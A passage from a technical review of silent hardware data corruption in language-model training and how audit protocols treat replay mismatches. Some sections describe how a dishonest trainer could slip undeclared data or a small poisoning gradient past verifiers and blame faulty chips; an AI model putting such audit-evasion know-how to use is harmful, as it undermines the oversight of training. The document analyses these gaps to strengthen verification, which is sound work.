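Here $g_j$ is the healthy node's gradient at step $j$ and $g'_j$ is the faulty node's. The worst result was 5.1 percent, on Node 11, and the median across the 15 nodes was 0.8 percent. So even badly wrong individual values changed the overall gradient only slightly.

All 15 nodes made errors in this test, including the three that had made none in the submodule test. Node 14, which had rarely failed before, produced a different gradient at every step. Ma and colleagues suggest that the frequent copying in the submodule test kept the accelerators less busy and so made errors rarer. ByteDance's heavy logging had a similar effect on some of its defective GPUs.

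### The same loss with different weights

Ma and colleagues then let both nodes in each pair train for 2,500 steps without correction. Each faulty node's loss stayed almost identical to its healthy partner's, but their weights moved steadily apart. On Node 13, the weights matched exactly for the first 450 steps and then began to drift quickly.

Node 10 corrupted its computations throughout the tests with no visible effect on its loss, so a normal loss curve is poor evidence that a trainer's hardware worked properly.

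Most of the models drifted at a similar speed, although some nodes made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the speed depends more on the loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights) than on the fault. An error changes the weights slightly, and later training steps carry the two models further apart even without new errors.

Suppose one fault moves the weights a thousand times as far as another, and training doubles any such difference every 20 steps (an invented figure). The smaller difference would reach the larger one's initial size in about 200 steps, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A verifier can therefore learn little about the size of the original error from the gap at the end of a long segment, and would learn more by comparing the two runs one step after they diverged.

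The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of questions. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy node with the training data in a different order. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the new order changed 6.7 percent of the model's answers. The faulty nodes changed at most 6.2 percent, apart from one run that failed completely.

Excluding failed runs, the faulty nodes also changed fewer answers than the new data order on four of the other five tasks. The exception was a set of science questions, where Node 9 changed 21.5 percent of the answers, compared with 14.6 percent for the new order. Two of the faulty nodes changed no answers on any task.

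In the failed CosmosQA run, on Node 6, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. The loss also spiked on Nodes 4 and 7, but earlier, and those models recovered. The final damage therefore depended partly on how much training remained after the spike.

### Settings that make the damage worse

Researchers at Amazon later trained models on 12 faulty nodes to find out which settings made the damage worse. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step. At a rate of 0.0005, the worst node's final loss was only 0.17 percent above the healthy node's. At 0.005, five nodes finished at least 0.5 percent worse or failed to train properly, although the healthy node did better than at the lower rate.

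Most of this extra damage happened early. Training usually starts with a warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises gradually. When the researchers started the faulty nodes from a healthy checkpoint saved after warm-up, with the learning rate still at 0.005, the worst node finished only 0.05 percent above the healthy one.

Whether a node made errors also depended on the model's size. One node made no errors with the standard model, but training a wider model on it eventually produced NaN values, so testing it only with the smaller model would have missed the fault.

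The damage from a defective device depends on the training settings as well as the fault, so the same device can ruin one run and do no visible harm in another.

### Flipping bits in a healthy GPU

Defective nodes are scarce, and researchers cannot control where or when real faults occur. Injecting errors lets them choose the location and timing and repeat the experiment many times.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped one bit in the input of a matrix-multiplication instruction on a single GPU just before the instruction ran. They restored the bit afterwards, so the error could spread only through the result. In the first tests, they trained a 60-million-weight model for 1,000 steps and injected errors in about one step in ten.

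Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss, with some raising it and others producing NaN values. When the researchers tried flipping the sign bit and the upper exponent bits in each of the model's 15 matrix-multiplication kernels, every run ended with different weights from the fault-free run, even when the loss was normal. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern on real defective hardware.

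Errors in the backward pass did far more damage than errors in the forward pass. The length of the gradient is normally about 2 in this model, but some backward errors raised it to between 100 and $10^{19}$. Trainers usually limit such jumps by gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient $g$ if it is longer than a chosen limit $\tau$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\, g$$

Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping prevented most of the severe damage but unexpectedly erased the entire gradient when a fault made its length infinite, because the factor $\tau / \infty$ is zero. The optimizer then updates the weights using only its averages of earlier gradients. The record of such a step would look as if the trainer had left out the declared data, although the trainer had processed it.

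The frequency of the errors also made a large difference:

| Steps with an injected error | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.30 |

Google confirmed corruption in about one step in 6,700 while training Gemini 2.5, which is rarer than any rate in the table. The comparison is rough, because Google's figure is a minimum and one error in 1,000 steps amounts to about one error in this whole experiment. It still suggests that an isolated fault would seldom be visible in the final loss.

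Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector that repeats a training step when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly. In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, it brought the final loss back to the fault-free level and added about 1 percent to the training time. The researchers switched off the error injection during the repeat, so they did not test the case of a defective GPU that makes the same error again. The detector is designed to catch only harmful updates, so smaller errors would remain in the weights.

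### Large errors that fade and small ones that last

*TrainSDC* compares the immediate effect of an error with the effect that remains at the end of training. The researchers trained two small models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. In 1 percent of the steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component by flipping four random bits in each number. They recorded the largest gap in the loss and the gap at the last step, and compared both with the differences between fault-free runs.

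Errors in the feed-forward network caused some of the largest jumps in the loss, but later training largely corrected them. Errors in the queries and keys had little effect at first but led to the largest gap at the end.

Attention compares queries with keys to give each token a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fault raises the last score from 0 to 20, the weights become almost exactly 0, 0 and 1. The output is still a weighted average of the tokens' values, so its size looks normal, but nearly all of it now comes from the wrong token. The gradients then adjust the model based on this false connection.

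In the backward pass, the damage depended more on the size of the gradients than on the component. Gradients are usually small, so many of their upper exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these to 1 makes the gradient much larger. For example, $2^{-20}$ has the exponent code 107 in bfloat16, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 16 from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, while flipping the bit worth 8 from 1 to 0 divides it by 256.

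*TrainSDC* uses this to protect the backward pass. The method multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the pass and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update, so the scaling cancels out when the hardware works properly. In the example, scaling raises the exponent code to 122, or 01111010. The bit worth 16 is now 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536 instead of multiplying it by that amount. Scaling can thus reduce the damage from the same physical error from great to almost none.

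The full method also computes the queries and keys twice and monitors the size of other values. In a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, corrupting only ten numbers each time made the final weights differ by 0.69 percent from those of a fault-free run. With protection, the difference was 0.03 percent. Some of that may be ordinary variation, because the training was not fully deterministic.

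### How realistic the injected errors are

Real circuits seldom fail by flipping one random bit. Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator-hours to study faults in a data-center GPU and found about 25,000 combinations of fault and test program that caused silent corruption. When a fault flipped bits in floating-point numbers, the exponent bits were the least likely to change. Flips in those bits caused the damage in the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, so experiments that always flip an exponent bit probably overstate the harm done by a typical wrong value.

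The same experiments may understate how many values one fault can corrupt. In the simulations, faults in some control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of an execution unit's output, mostly by leaving zeros where results should have been. The zeros appeared partly because the output memory contained zeros at the start of the test. In real training, an operation that failed to run might leave old data there instead.

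For *LLM-PRISM*, researchers simulated circuit faults in an NVIDIA H100, collected more than 6,000 error patterns, and injected them into 7,664 training runs. They trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, each on 16 GPUs with one of them faulty. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of the fault-free value. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

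When the fault occurred in 1 percent of the steps, perplexity was no worse than in the fault-free run, but the weights kept drifting away from that run's weights. Some models with a normal loss curve still did worse than fault-free models on language tests, so an honest trainer who accepts such a fault may end up with a slightly worse model.

The injection studies differ on which errors are most dangerous. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the backward pass did the most damage, whereas in *LLM-PRISM* errors in the weight gradients had little effect. One reason may be that *LLM-PRISM* averaged gradients across 16 GPUs, which reduces one GPU's error to a sixteenth of its size. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU and chose bits likely to cause large errors.

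| Study | Source of the errors | Largest model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Real defects in 15 nodes | 8 billion weights | The whole model runs on one faulty node |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Single bit flips in matrix multiplication | 1.3 billion | No faults in other operations |
| *LLM-PRISM* | Patterns from simulated circuits | 355 million | The researchers choose how often a fault strikes |
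| *TrainSDC* | Four bit flips in each affected number | About 1 billion | Random flips, not patterns from real circuits |

Real defective nodes provide the best evidence of what hardware faults look like, but researchers cannot tell from them which circuit caused which effect. The effects may also look different in a large run, where gradients from thousands of healthy accelerators dilute one node's errors. Injecting errors is better suited to explaining why an error fades or persists, but the results do not predict how much damage a real fault will do.

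Still, the studies all show that a fault can change the weights without visibly changing the loss. This happened on real hardware and with several kinds of injected error.

### What the size of a mismatch can reveal

Unless the original training was deterministic, a small mismatch in the replay can be mistaken for a rounding difference. Even if it was deterministic, the size of the mismatch does not show whether the cause was a hardware fault, a software bug or a false record.

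Very large errors can be more informative, but a loss spike alone is not enough to identify a hardware fault. Too high a learning rate can also cause spikes on healthy hardware, and Altenbernd and colleagues could not distinguish some of the spikes they caused from normal training behavior. They consider a sudden jump in the attention scores much stronger evidence. In their tests, these scores reached $3 \times 10^{20}$, which a normal weight update could hardly produce. A checkpoint does not contain the scores, so the verifier would need a log of them or a way to reproduce the error.

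Between these extremes, a fault and a deliberate change to the data can have effects of similar size. Ma and colleagues used 256 sequences of text in each step of the gradient test. Suppose a dishonest trainer replaces one of them with an undeclared text. If each sequence's gradient has length $g$ and they all point in unrelated directions, their average has length $g/16$, because 16 is the square root of 256. Replacing one sequence changes the average by about $\sqrt{2}\,g/256$, which is

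$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,g/256}{g/16} \approx 9\%$$

of its length. In practice the gradients partly agree, which makes their average longer and the percentage smaller. Node 11's worst error was 5.1 percent. A verifier who found a difference of that size after one step could not tell from its size whether the trainer had a defective node or had secretly replaced one text in the batch.

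## How audit protocols treat a mismatch

An auditor can seldom tell the cause of a mismatch from its size, so the audit's rules determine what happens to an honest trainer with a faulty chip. Three published protocols cover audits for customers who pay someone else to train a model. All three allow for rounding differences but attribute any other wrong result to a dishonest party, and none of the papers discusses silent hardware faults.

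### Two trainers and a referee

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same training job to two or more trainers and accepts the model if they return the same hash. If the hashes differ, a referee, who may be the client, has to find out whose result is wrong. The referee lacks the resources to train the model, so the protocol narrows the dispute to one small calculation. A cryptographic proof of correct training would make the second trainer unnecessary, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

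The referee first looks for the training step where the two trainers diverge. Each trainer logs the hashes of a few checkpoints during the run, and the referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. Both trainers then rerun the steps between that checkpoint and the previous one, logging hashes at closer intervals. They repeat this until a single step remains. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the reruns add up to less than 6 percent of the original work.

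The referee next narrows the dispute to one operator, a single operation such as a matrix multiplication. For every operator in the disputed step, each trainer sends a hash that covers its inputs, its output and its place in the network. The referee picks the first operator for which the trainers' hashes differ. If the trainers disagree about its inputs or its place in the network, the referee can settle the dispute using earlier hashes and the client's specification. If they disagree only about its output, the referee recomputes the operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

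This all assumes that "honest servers will always compute the same result for the same program". Different GPU models can compute different results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every GPU do additions in the same order. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 percent longer with RepOps on an NVIDIA A100 and 374 percent longer on the older T4. The published version supports only jobs that run on a single GPU.

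Like ByteDance's deterministic settings, RepOps cannot correct hardware errors. The paper mentions faults only once, in a warning that trainers who use the same data center might suffer "related faults" and all fail together. It does not discuss an isolated error on one honest trainer's GPU.

### The honest trainer who contradicts its own record

Suppose two honest trainers, A and B, each train for 8,000 steps and log a hash every 400 steps. At step 5,312, one of A's GPUs returns a wrong product. A does not notice, and the error affects all its later checkpoints.

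The hashes first differ at step 5,600, so both trainers go back to step 5,200 and rerun 400 steps. This time A's GPU works properly, and A gets the same checkpoints as B, including the one at step 5,600, which no longer matches the hash A sent before. The protocol requires each new list to end with the hash the trainer has already sent, so A's list matches B's except in the last entry. The same thing happens in the next round.

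| Round | Spacing of the hashes | First difference if the error does not recur | First difference if it recurs every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 steps | Step 5,600 | Step 5,600 |
| 2 | 20 steps | Step 5,600 | Step 5,320 |
| 3 | 1 step | Step 5,600 | Step 5,312 |

If the error does not recur, the search ends at step 5,600, where A's GPU made no mistake. A then sends the operator hashes for that step. The referee combines them and checks the result against the checkpoint hash A sent earlier. The result matches B's hash instead, so A loses. Arun and colleagues included this check to stop a cheater from changing its account halfway through the dispute. An honest trainer fails it here because its GPU has gone back to computing correctly.

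A trainer whose chip makes the same error every time also loses, but the search finds the step and operator where the error occurred, whereas after a one-off error it would lead to a step in which nothing went wrong. When the error repeats, the referee has the operator's inputs and wrong output, which engineers might use to work out what is wrong with the chip.

B would lose in the same way if the fault occurred in its original run. A fault can also occur during the dispute. If A's record is correct but its GPU makes an error in the rerun, A may send a wrong hash and lose to a dishonest B. A can guard against this by comparing the end of the rerun with its own record before replying, and repeating the rerun if they differ. The same comparison would alert a trainer whose original run was wrong, but Arun and colleagues describe no step for admitting and correcting an error.

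Faults in the referee's hardware are easier to handle. If the referee's chip miscalculates the disputed operator, the result will almost certainly match neither trainer's. The paper has no rule for this case, but the referee can repeat such a small calculation on several machines. It can repeat the hash check the same way, where an error could also lead it to blame an honest trainer.

In the example, the client still gets the right model, because the referee accepts B's result. The protocol by Arun and colleagues guarantees a correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If hardware can fail silently, that trainer must also have made no errors. Suppose A has its fault at step 5,312 and B starts skipping work at step 7,000. The results first differ at step 5,312, where A is wrong, so the referee rejects A and accepts B's false result. If B had cheated at step 2,000, the referee would have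 rejected B, and the client would have received A's model with the hardware error in it.

### An auditor and a judge

In the protocol of Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects the single trainer hires an auditor to retrain the model, and a judge can settle any dispute that follows. The judge can do only a little computing, such as one pass through the training data, but can penalize either the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who doesn't share the necessary hashes in time fails the audit.

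To get identical results on different types of GPU, the trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32-bit precision after each layer. Two GPUs may still round in opposite directions if the exact result lies about halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. In tests on two small models, this made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

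The rounding also usually removes hardware errors in 64-bit results that are far smaller than the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers, which is about one part in ten million. Nearly all the 64-bit errors in Alibaba's CPU tests were smaller than 0.02 percent, but 0.02 percent is more than a thousand times that gap, so many of these errors could survive rounding.

If a larger error occurs in the trainer's run, the auditor's retraining gives a different hash at the top of the tree. Because the trainer only has to read hashes from its stored tree, not rerun anything, the search finds the interval in which the fault occurred. But if the judge then reruns that interval on healthy hardware, the result matches the auditor's and the trainer is penalized.

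The rounding log can carry the effect of a hardware fault into the auditor's computation. Suppose healthy hardware computes 10.3, in units of the 32-bit spacing, but the trainer's faulty GPU computes 57.6. The trainer rounds to 58 and logs "up". The auditor computes 10.3 and would normally round to 10, but follows the log and gets 11. The results still differ, so the search still works. However, the auditor's model now differs from the one the trainer would have obtained on healthy hardware, so the client can't use it as an exact replacement.

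An auditor who retrains the whole model runs about the same risk of a fault as the trainer did. If the auditor's GPU makes an error, the hashes differ, the auditor accuses the trainer, and the judge's rerun supports the trainer. The auditor can easily avoid this by first repeating the disputed interval on another machine. The trainer can't correct an error in the original run this way, because it committed to the result before the dispute began. As with Verde's referee, a fault in the judge's hardware would probably produce a third result, which the judge could check by repeating the calculation.

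Srivastava and colleagues let the client hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a trainer whose cheating changes the weights. The client can also dispute an auditor's finding if another auditor disagrees, which helps when an auditor's machine has failed. If the fault is in the trainer's record, every auditor whose machine works correctly finds the same mismatch, and hiring more of them only adds to the evidence against the trainer. The trainer may also withdraw from the audit, but Srivastava and colleagues do not specify the consequences.

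### A committee and a tolerance

The third protocol, from *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), does not require a replay to match the original run bit for bit. In this protocol, a provider fine-tunes an existing model for a customer. The provider saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, for instance every 2,000 steps, and commits to all the checkpoints after training. A random draw then selects some of the intervals, and each member of a committee replays them from the provider's checkpoints.

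At the end of an interval, a committee member has two sets of weights, one from the replay and one from the provider's record. The member computes the gradient for each on the same batch and takes the difference for every weight. The protocol then compares 23 percentiles of these differences, including the largest one, with limits from honest runs:

$$P(p) \leq 3\,B(p) \qquad \text{for every percentile } p$$

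Here $P(p)$ is the $p$-th percentile of the differences in the interval. To find $B(p)$, Su and colleagues run honest training on several GPU models, record the largest difference for each weight, and take the $p$-th percentile of those largest differences. The factor of 3 is a safety margin. Both the absolute and the relative differences must pass. If a majority of the committee rejects even one interval, the provider loses its payment and some or all of a deposit.

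The limits leave little room for hardware faults. Su and colleagues tested them against an attacker who knew the limits and wanted to push a language model toward chosen wrong answers. The attacker computed a gradient for those answers and added a fraction of it to the normal gradient. With a checkpoint after every step, the largest fraction that passed was around one millionth. In another test, replacing a single input token with a wrong one exceeded the limits by a factor of about 700 on average.

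The tolerance would absorb a fault that changes the gradient by a similarly tiny amount, such as a flip in the last bit of a few numbers. It would probably not absorb the errors on Amazon's faulty nodes, where the worst gradient error had a median of 0.8 percent. That is thousands of times larger than the attacker's fraction, although the comparison is rough because the two gradients may differ in length. Longer intervals may need wider limits. Su and colleagues suggest limits that let an attacker add at most about one ten-thousandth, still far below 0.8 percent. An error early in a long interval also has time to grow or fade before the committee compares anything.

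To save time, the committee may check a random sample of the gradient's values. In one test, Su and colleagues used 200,000 of about 25 million values, or less than 1 percent. Such a check could miss a fault that noticeably changes only a few values.

Other parts of the protocol allow no tolerance. Fine-tuning often changes only some of a model's weights, and the rest of the returned model must match the original exactly. If a memory fault flips one bit in a weight that should not have changed, the model fails this check even if the flip has no practical effect. A processor that miscalculates the hash of a checkpoint would cause a similar failure.

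A committee protects well against faults in the verifiers' hardware. Su and colleagues base their cost estimates on five members, so three would have to reject an honest interval for the provider to lose. But if the provider's GPU made the error, every member with working hardware will find it and vote to reject. The protocol then penalizes the provider without giving it a chance to explain.

A fault can also occur while the customer is setting the limits. Because the procedure keeps the largest difference measured for each weight, one defective GPU among the test machines could raise the limits so much that forged results might pass. Su and colleagues have the committee verify the calibration, which could catch the error if members repeat the runs on other GPUs.

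### Replay between rival states

A customer who rejects a model after a failed replay loses some time and money, but in an international agreement, a failed replay might lead one government to accuse another of cheating. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for such agreements, and replay is part of the layers that use equipment outside the AI chips. Governments would build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, then use them to check whether a declared workload produces the declared result. Power meters and other sensors would help check that the declared work accounts for all the computing a data center did.

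The proposal concerns thousands of chips running for several months. A job on 5,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 10.8 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, it would have about six incidents. Negotiators would therefore have to expect hardware faults even in compliant training.

Baker and colleagues combine replay with other layers of verification, including security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so investigators could check the other layers before treating a mismatch as a violation. They also urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement would rule out an automatic penalty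 like the one in OVIG.

If a state refuses to cooperate, others could presume a violation. This may be hard on an honest trainer, because operators routinely remove faulty GPUs from their clusters. By the time an inspector asks for the chip that caused a mismatch, the trainer may have returned it to the manufacturer.

The verifier also has to consider what kind of cheating to expect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives rival states as examples of a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Such an adversary looks for gaps in the monitoring and complies only where it is likely to get caught. Random checks can deter it even if they cover only a small part of the work, as long as a failed check has consequences.

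Cankaya studied inference, the use of a finished model, and found that its results are reproducible to the last bit if the developer records a few details, such as the GPU model, software versions and batch sizes. The exceptions were programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. With the recorded details, the adversary can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding, and verification becomes "a simple pass/fail".

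Hardware faults give the adversary another excuse for a mismatch. If verifiers accept claims of chip failure without evidence, a covert adversary can cheat in a few segments and blame the hardware whenever a check fails. If verifiers never accept such claims, some honest trainers will fail the audit. A fixed allowance, such as one unexplained mismatch per audit, also lets the adversary cheat, because a random sample will seldom contain two false segments if there are few of them in the run.

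Cankaya also reports that different cards of the same GPU model gave identical outputs, and concludes that manufacturing defects do not explain the variation between runs. That conclusion mainly concerns defective cores that the manufacturer switches off before sale, which do not affect the arithmetic of the remaining cores. If Meta's estimate of about one fault per thousand devices is roughly right, a few rented cards are unlikely to include one that silently miscalculates.

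One of Cankaya's tools might let a referee recompute a disputed operator without trusting anyone's GPU. The program runs on ordinary CPUs and predicts the results of several NVIDIA GPU models bit for bit. In a test on one attention block with a 4,000-token input, it got all 71 million values right. It covers only the forward pass, so it could not yet settle disputes about gradients.

### Rarity, replicas and appeals

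Silent faults are too rare to matter for small jobs. The cost example in Su et al. implies about 30 hours of training on one GPU. At ByteDance's fault rate, such a run has about a one in 60,000 chance of a fault, and the committee would probably not check the affected interval. The paper already allows for a one in 200 chance that an honest provider fails because of rounding.

But the chance of meeting a fault grows with the size of the run. A committee that checks 5 percent of the intervals has a one in 200 chance of meeting one in a run of about 190,000 GPU-hours. The largest Llama 3 model took more than a hundred times as many GPU-hours. However, ByteDance's rate counts only the faults that its checks caught. The faults they missed matter more in an audit, and nobody has measured how common those are.

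It may also be reasonable to hold trainers responsible for their hardware. A customer who ordered a correct model can reasonably reject a corrupted one, whoever is to blame. Trainers who bear the loss also have a reason to look for faults, and ByteDance's checks slowed training by less than 1 percent. This argument supports a refund or a modest penalty, but it does not justify calling the trainer dishonest, as Arun and colleagues do with every trainer whose result the referee rejects. It is also much weaker when the penalty is a public accusation against a government.

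Adding replicas works well against faults on the verifier's side, as OVIG's committee shows, but it helps less on the trainer's side. Verde needs at least one run without errors, which becomes less likely as runs get longer. At ByteDance's rate, a run the size of Llama 3's would average about 11 incidents. If nobody corrected them, fewer than one run in 10,000 would be free of errors, so even a dozen honest trainers would probably each return a different wrong model.

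Comparing results more often would limit the damage from each fault to one segment of one trainer's work. Three trainers could compare hashes after every segment, and any trainer in the minority could copy the majority's checkpoint and continue from there. But the client would have to pay for the whole run three times, which few could afford for a large model. Under an agreement between states, the trainer would also have to share the weights, which it usually wants to keep secret.

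A much cheaper option is to let the trainer appeal. A trainer who loses a dispute could say that a chip had failed, go back to the last sound checkpoint and train again from there. The client would get a correct model, and the trainer would pay for the repeated work. If the client finds the fault early, this may be enough for both sides.

A covert adversary could also appeal a mismatch. It could train on undeclared data, wait to see whether the verifier checks that segment, and blame a faulty chip if it does. If the only consequence is having to repeat the segment, the adversary has little to lose by cheating. An appeal therefore needs to carry a penalty or meet a standard of evidence, and preferably both.

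Another replay on healthy hardware cannot meet that standard, so the trainer needs evidence about the chip itself, such as a log of which GPU did the disputed work and a test in which that GPU makes errors again.

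## A worked audit of an honest run: how many mismatches to expect

A hypothetical audit shows how often an honest trainer would need to explain a mismatch. The trainer uses deterministic settings and runs 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, the figures published for Llama 3. The trainer commits to a checkpoint every hour, which gives 54 × 24 = 1,296 segments. The verifier picks 100 of these at random and replays each on the same number of GPUs of the same type. A replay counts as a mismatch if its closing checkpoint differs from the trainer's by even one bit.

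To keep the arithmetic simple, we first assume that each hardware incident changes the saved weights in exactly one segment and that the trainer notices none of the incidents.

### From GPU-hours to a probability

The run takes 21.2 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours, the expected numbers of incidents in the run and in the sample are

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 1{,}296}{1.94 \text{ million}} \approx 10.9, \qquad \lambda = 10.9 \times \frac{100}{1{,}296} \approx 0.84.$$

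If incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly $m$ mismatches in the sample:

$$P(m) = \frac{\lambda^m e^{-\lambda}}{m!}$$

The probability of no mismatch is $e^{-0.84} \approx 0.43$, so an honest trainer has a 57 percent chance of at least one mismatch. At Llama 3's rate of one incident per 3.54 million GPU-hours, the run would have six incidents, the sample would contain 0.46 on average, and the chance of a mismatch would fall to 37 percent.

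The verifier's GPUs can fail too. The replays take 100 × 16,384 = 1.64 million GPU-hours, as many as the trainer spent on the same segments. If the verifier's GPUs are as reliable as the trainer's, λ doubles to about 1.69 and the chance of at least one mismatch rises from 57 to 81 percent.

| Mismatches in 100 segments | Llama 3's rate, trainer's faults only | ByteDance's rate, trainer's faults only | ByteDance's rate, faults on both sides |
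|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% | 19% |
| One | 29% | 36% | 31% |
| Two | 7% | 15% | 26% |
| Three or more | 1% | 5% | 24% |

The expected number of mismatches depends on how many GPU-hours the verifier replays, not on the length of the run. A 108-day run would have twice as many incidents, but 100 of its segments would still contain 0.84 incidents on average.

### Comparing the published rates

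Both rates come from small numbers of incidents. The 95 percent confidence interval for ByteDance's rate implies a chance of roughly 40 to 75 percent that the trainer's faults cause a mismatch. The interval for Llama 3's rate implies a chance of roughly 15 to 65 percent.

A later run at Meta provides a third figure. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) classifies the unexpected interruptions during pre-training on about 32,000 GPUs. It attributes 37 of them, or 5.5 percent, to numerical problems or silent data corruption (SDC). Training had an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, that gives

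$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 8 \times 24}{2.3 \times 0.055} \approx 1.5 \text{ million GPU-hours per incident.}$$

This is more than twice Llama 3's rate, but the category is broader. It includes NaN errors, some of which may have come from software bugs.

| Source | Incidents counted | GPU-hours per incident | Expected in 100 segments | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions attributed to SDC | 3.54 million | 0.46 | 37% |
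| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | Interruptions attributed to numerical problems or SDC | About 1.5 million | 1.08 | 66% |
| Lei and colleagues, whole deployment | Corruption that continuous checks confirmed | 1.94 million | 0.84 | 57% |

We cannot include Google's figure for Gemini 2.5, one corrupted step in about 6,700, in this table. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the run used several pods of 8,960 chips each, but we would also need the exact number of pods and the length of a step to convert the figure to chip-hours.

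Rates from older chips may not apply to newer ones. The same paper reports that earlier TPUs relied on software to find silent corruption, while Google built some of the protection into the hardware of Ironwood, a newer generation. This may lower the rate of undetected errors, but we can't estimate by how much from the rates above, because they come from GPUs.

### Faults that never reach the final record

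The published rates count faults that operators noticed and could correct by returning to a sound checkpoint. The example applies these rates to a trainer who has no checks for such faults.

ByteDance's figures give a rough idea of how much the checks help. Only three of its 18 incidents caused visible training failures, so a trainer who corrected only those would leave the other 15 in the record. ByteDance knows of one faulty GPU that its continuous checks missed. If that GPU caused a single incident, the checks missed one incident per 35 million GPU-hours.

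| Trainer's response to faults | Incidents left in the 54-day run | Expected in 100 segments | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects none | 10.9 | 0.84 | 57% |
| Corrects visible failures | 9.1 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Corrects what continuous checks find | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5% |

The last row is optimistic, because ByteDance's other methods of finding missed faults could have overlooked some too. Even so, it suggests that a trainer can avoid most failed replays by checking the arithmetic during training. The table covers only the trainer's faults, and the verifier would need similar checks to avoid adding its own mismatches.

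Watching the loss is a poor substitute for replay. Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 percent. At first the loss differed from an unmodified run's by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

Some very small errors may also disappear before the next checkpoint, for instance through rounding, but an error must disappear completely to pass a bit-for-bit comparison. If half of all incidents left no trace in the weights, the chance of a mismatch from the trainer's faults would fall from 57 to 34 percent. No published study measures the actual share of incidents that leave no trace.

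### A defective GPU that stays in the cluster

Assuming that each incident affects only one segment underestimates the mismatches for a trainer who doesn't notice faults. ByteDance removed GPUs after confirming that they were faulty, which limited how often each one could corrupt a job. Without such checks, a defective GPU may stay in use until the end of the run.

Suppose one GPU makes an error every two days on average. Over 54 days it corrupts about 27 segments, and a sample of 100 segments would contain about two of them. This GPU alone creates an 88 percent chance of at least one mismatch. If it made errors every few seconds, as some of ByteDance's defective GPUs did, nearly every replay would fail.

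Other defective GPUs might cause no mismatch. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU that had produced silent errors, and the loss diverged in only one run.

Because of this variation, the Poisson formula can be badly wrong even when the average rate is right. If one honest run in five contains a GPU that corrupts 54 segments and the other four have no faults, the average is still about 11 corrupted segments per run, as in the example. But only about 20 percent of honest trainers would have any mismatch, and those who did would have about four each. Under the Poisson formula with λ = 0.84, four or more mismatches would occur in only about 1 percent of audits, so a verifier who relied on it might conclude that such a trainer was almost certainly cheating.

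Removing defective GPUs makes an honest trainer much less likely to have a mismatch. In the example, the chance would be 70 percent at the rate ByteDance saw in the first half of its deployment and 37 percent at the rate it saw in the second half.

Better screening before a run should also help. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta tests servers with AMD's MI350X accelerators before adding them to its training clusters. Meta's replay-based check catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's tool. During training, the same check flags steps whose results change when repeated. Meta then compares all the GPUs in the server and identifies the one whose results differ from the rest.

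Screening cannot reduce the rate to zero, because hardware can wear out during a run. The cloud provider that Ma and colleagues describe includes a short training run with known correct results in its tests, but it can run the tests only when no customer is using the machine. An auditor should therefore ask when the trainer last tested its hardware.

### Larger clusters

If the number of segments and their length stay the same, expected mismatches increase in proportion to the number of GPUs. The table uses ByteDance's rate and 100 one-hour segments.

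| GPUs in the run | Expected from the trainer's faults | Chance of a mismatch, trainer's faults only | Chance of a mismatch, faults on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 5% | 10% |
| 4,096 | 0.21 | 19% | 34% |
| 16,384 | 0.84 | 57% | 81% |
| 32,768 | 1.69 | 81% | 97% |
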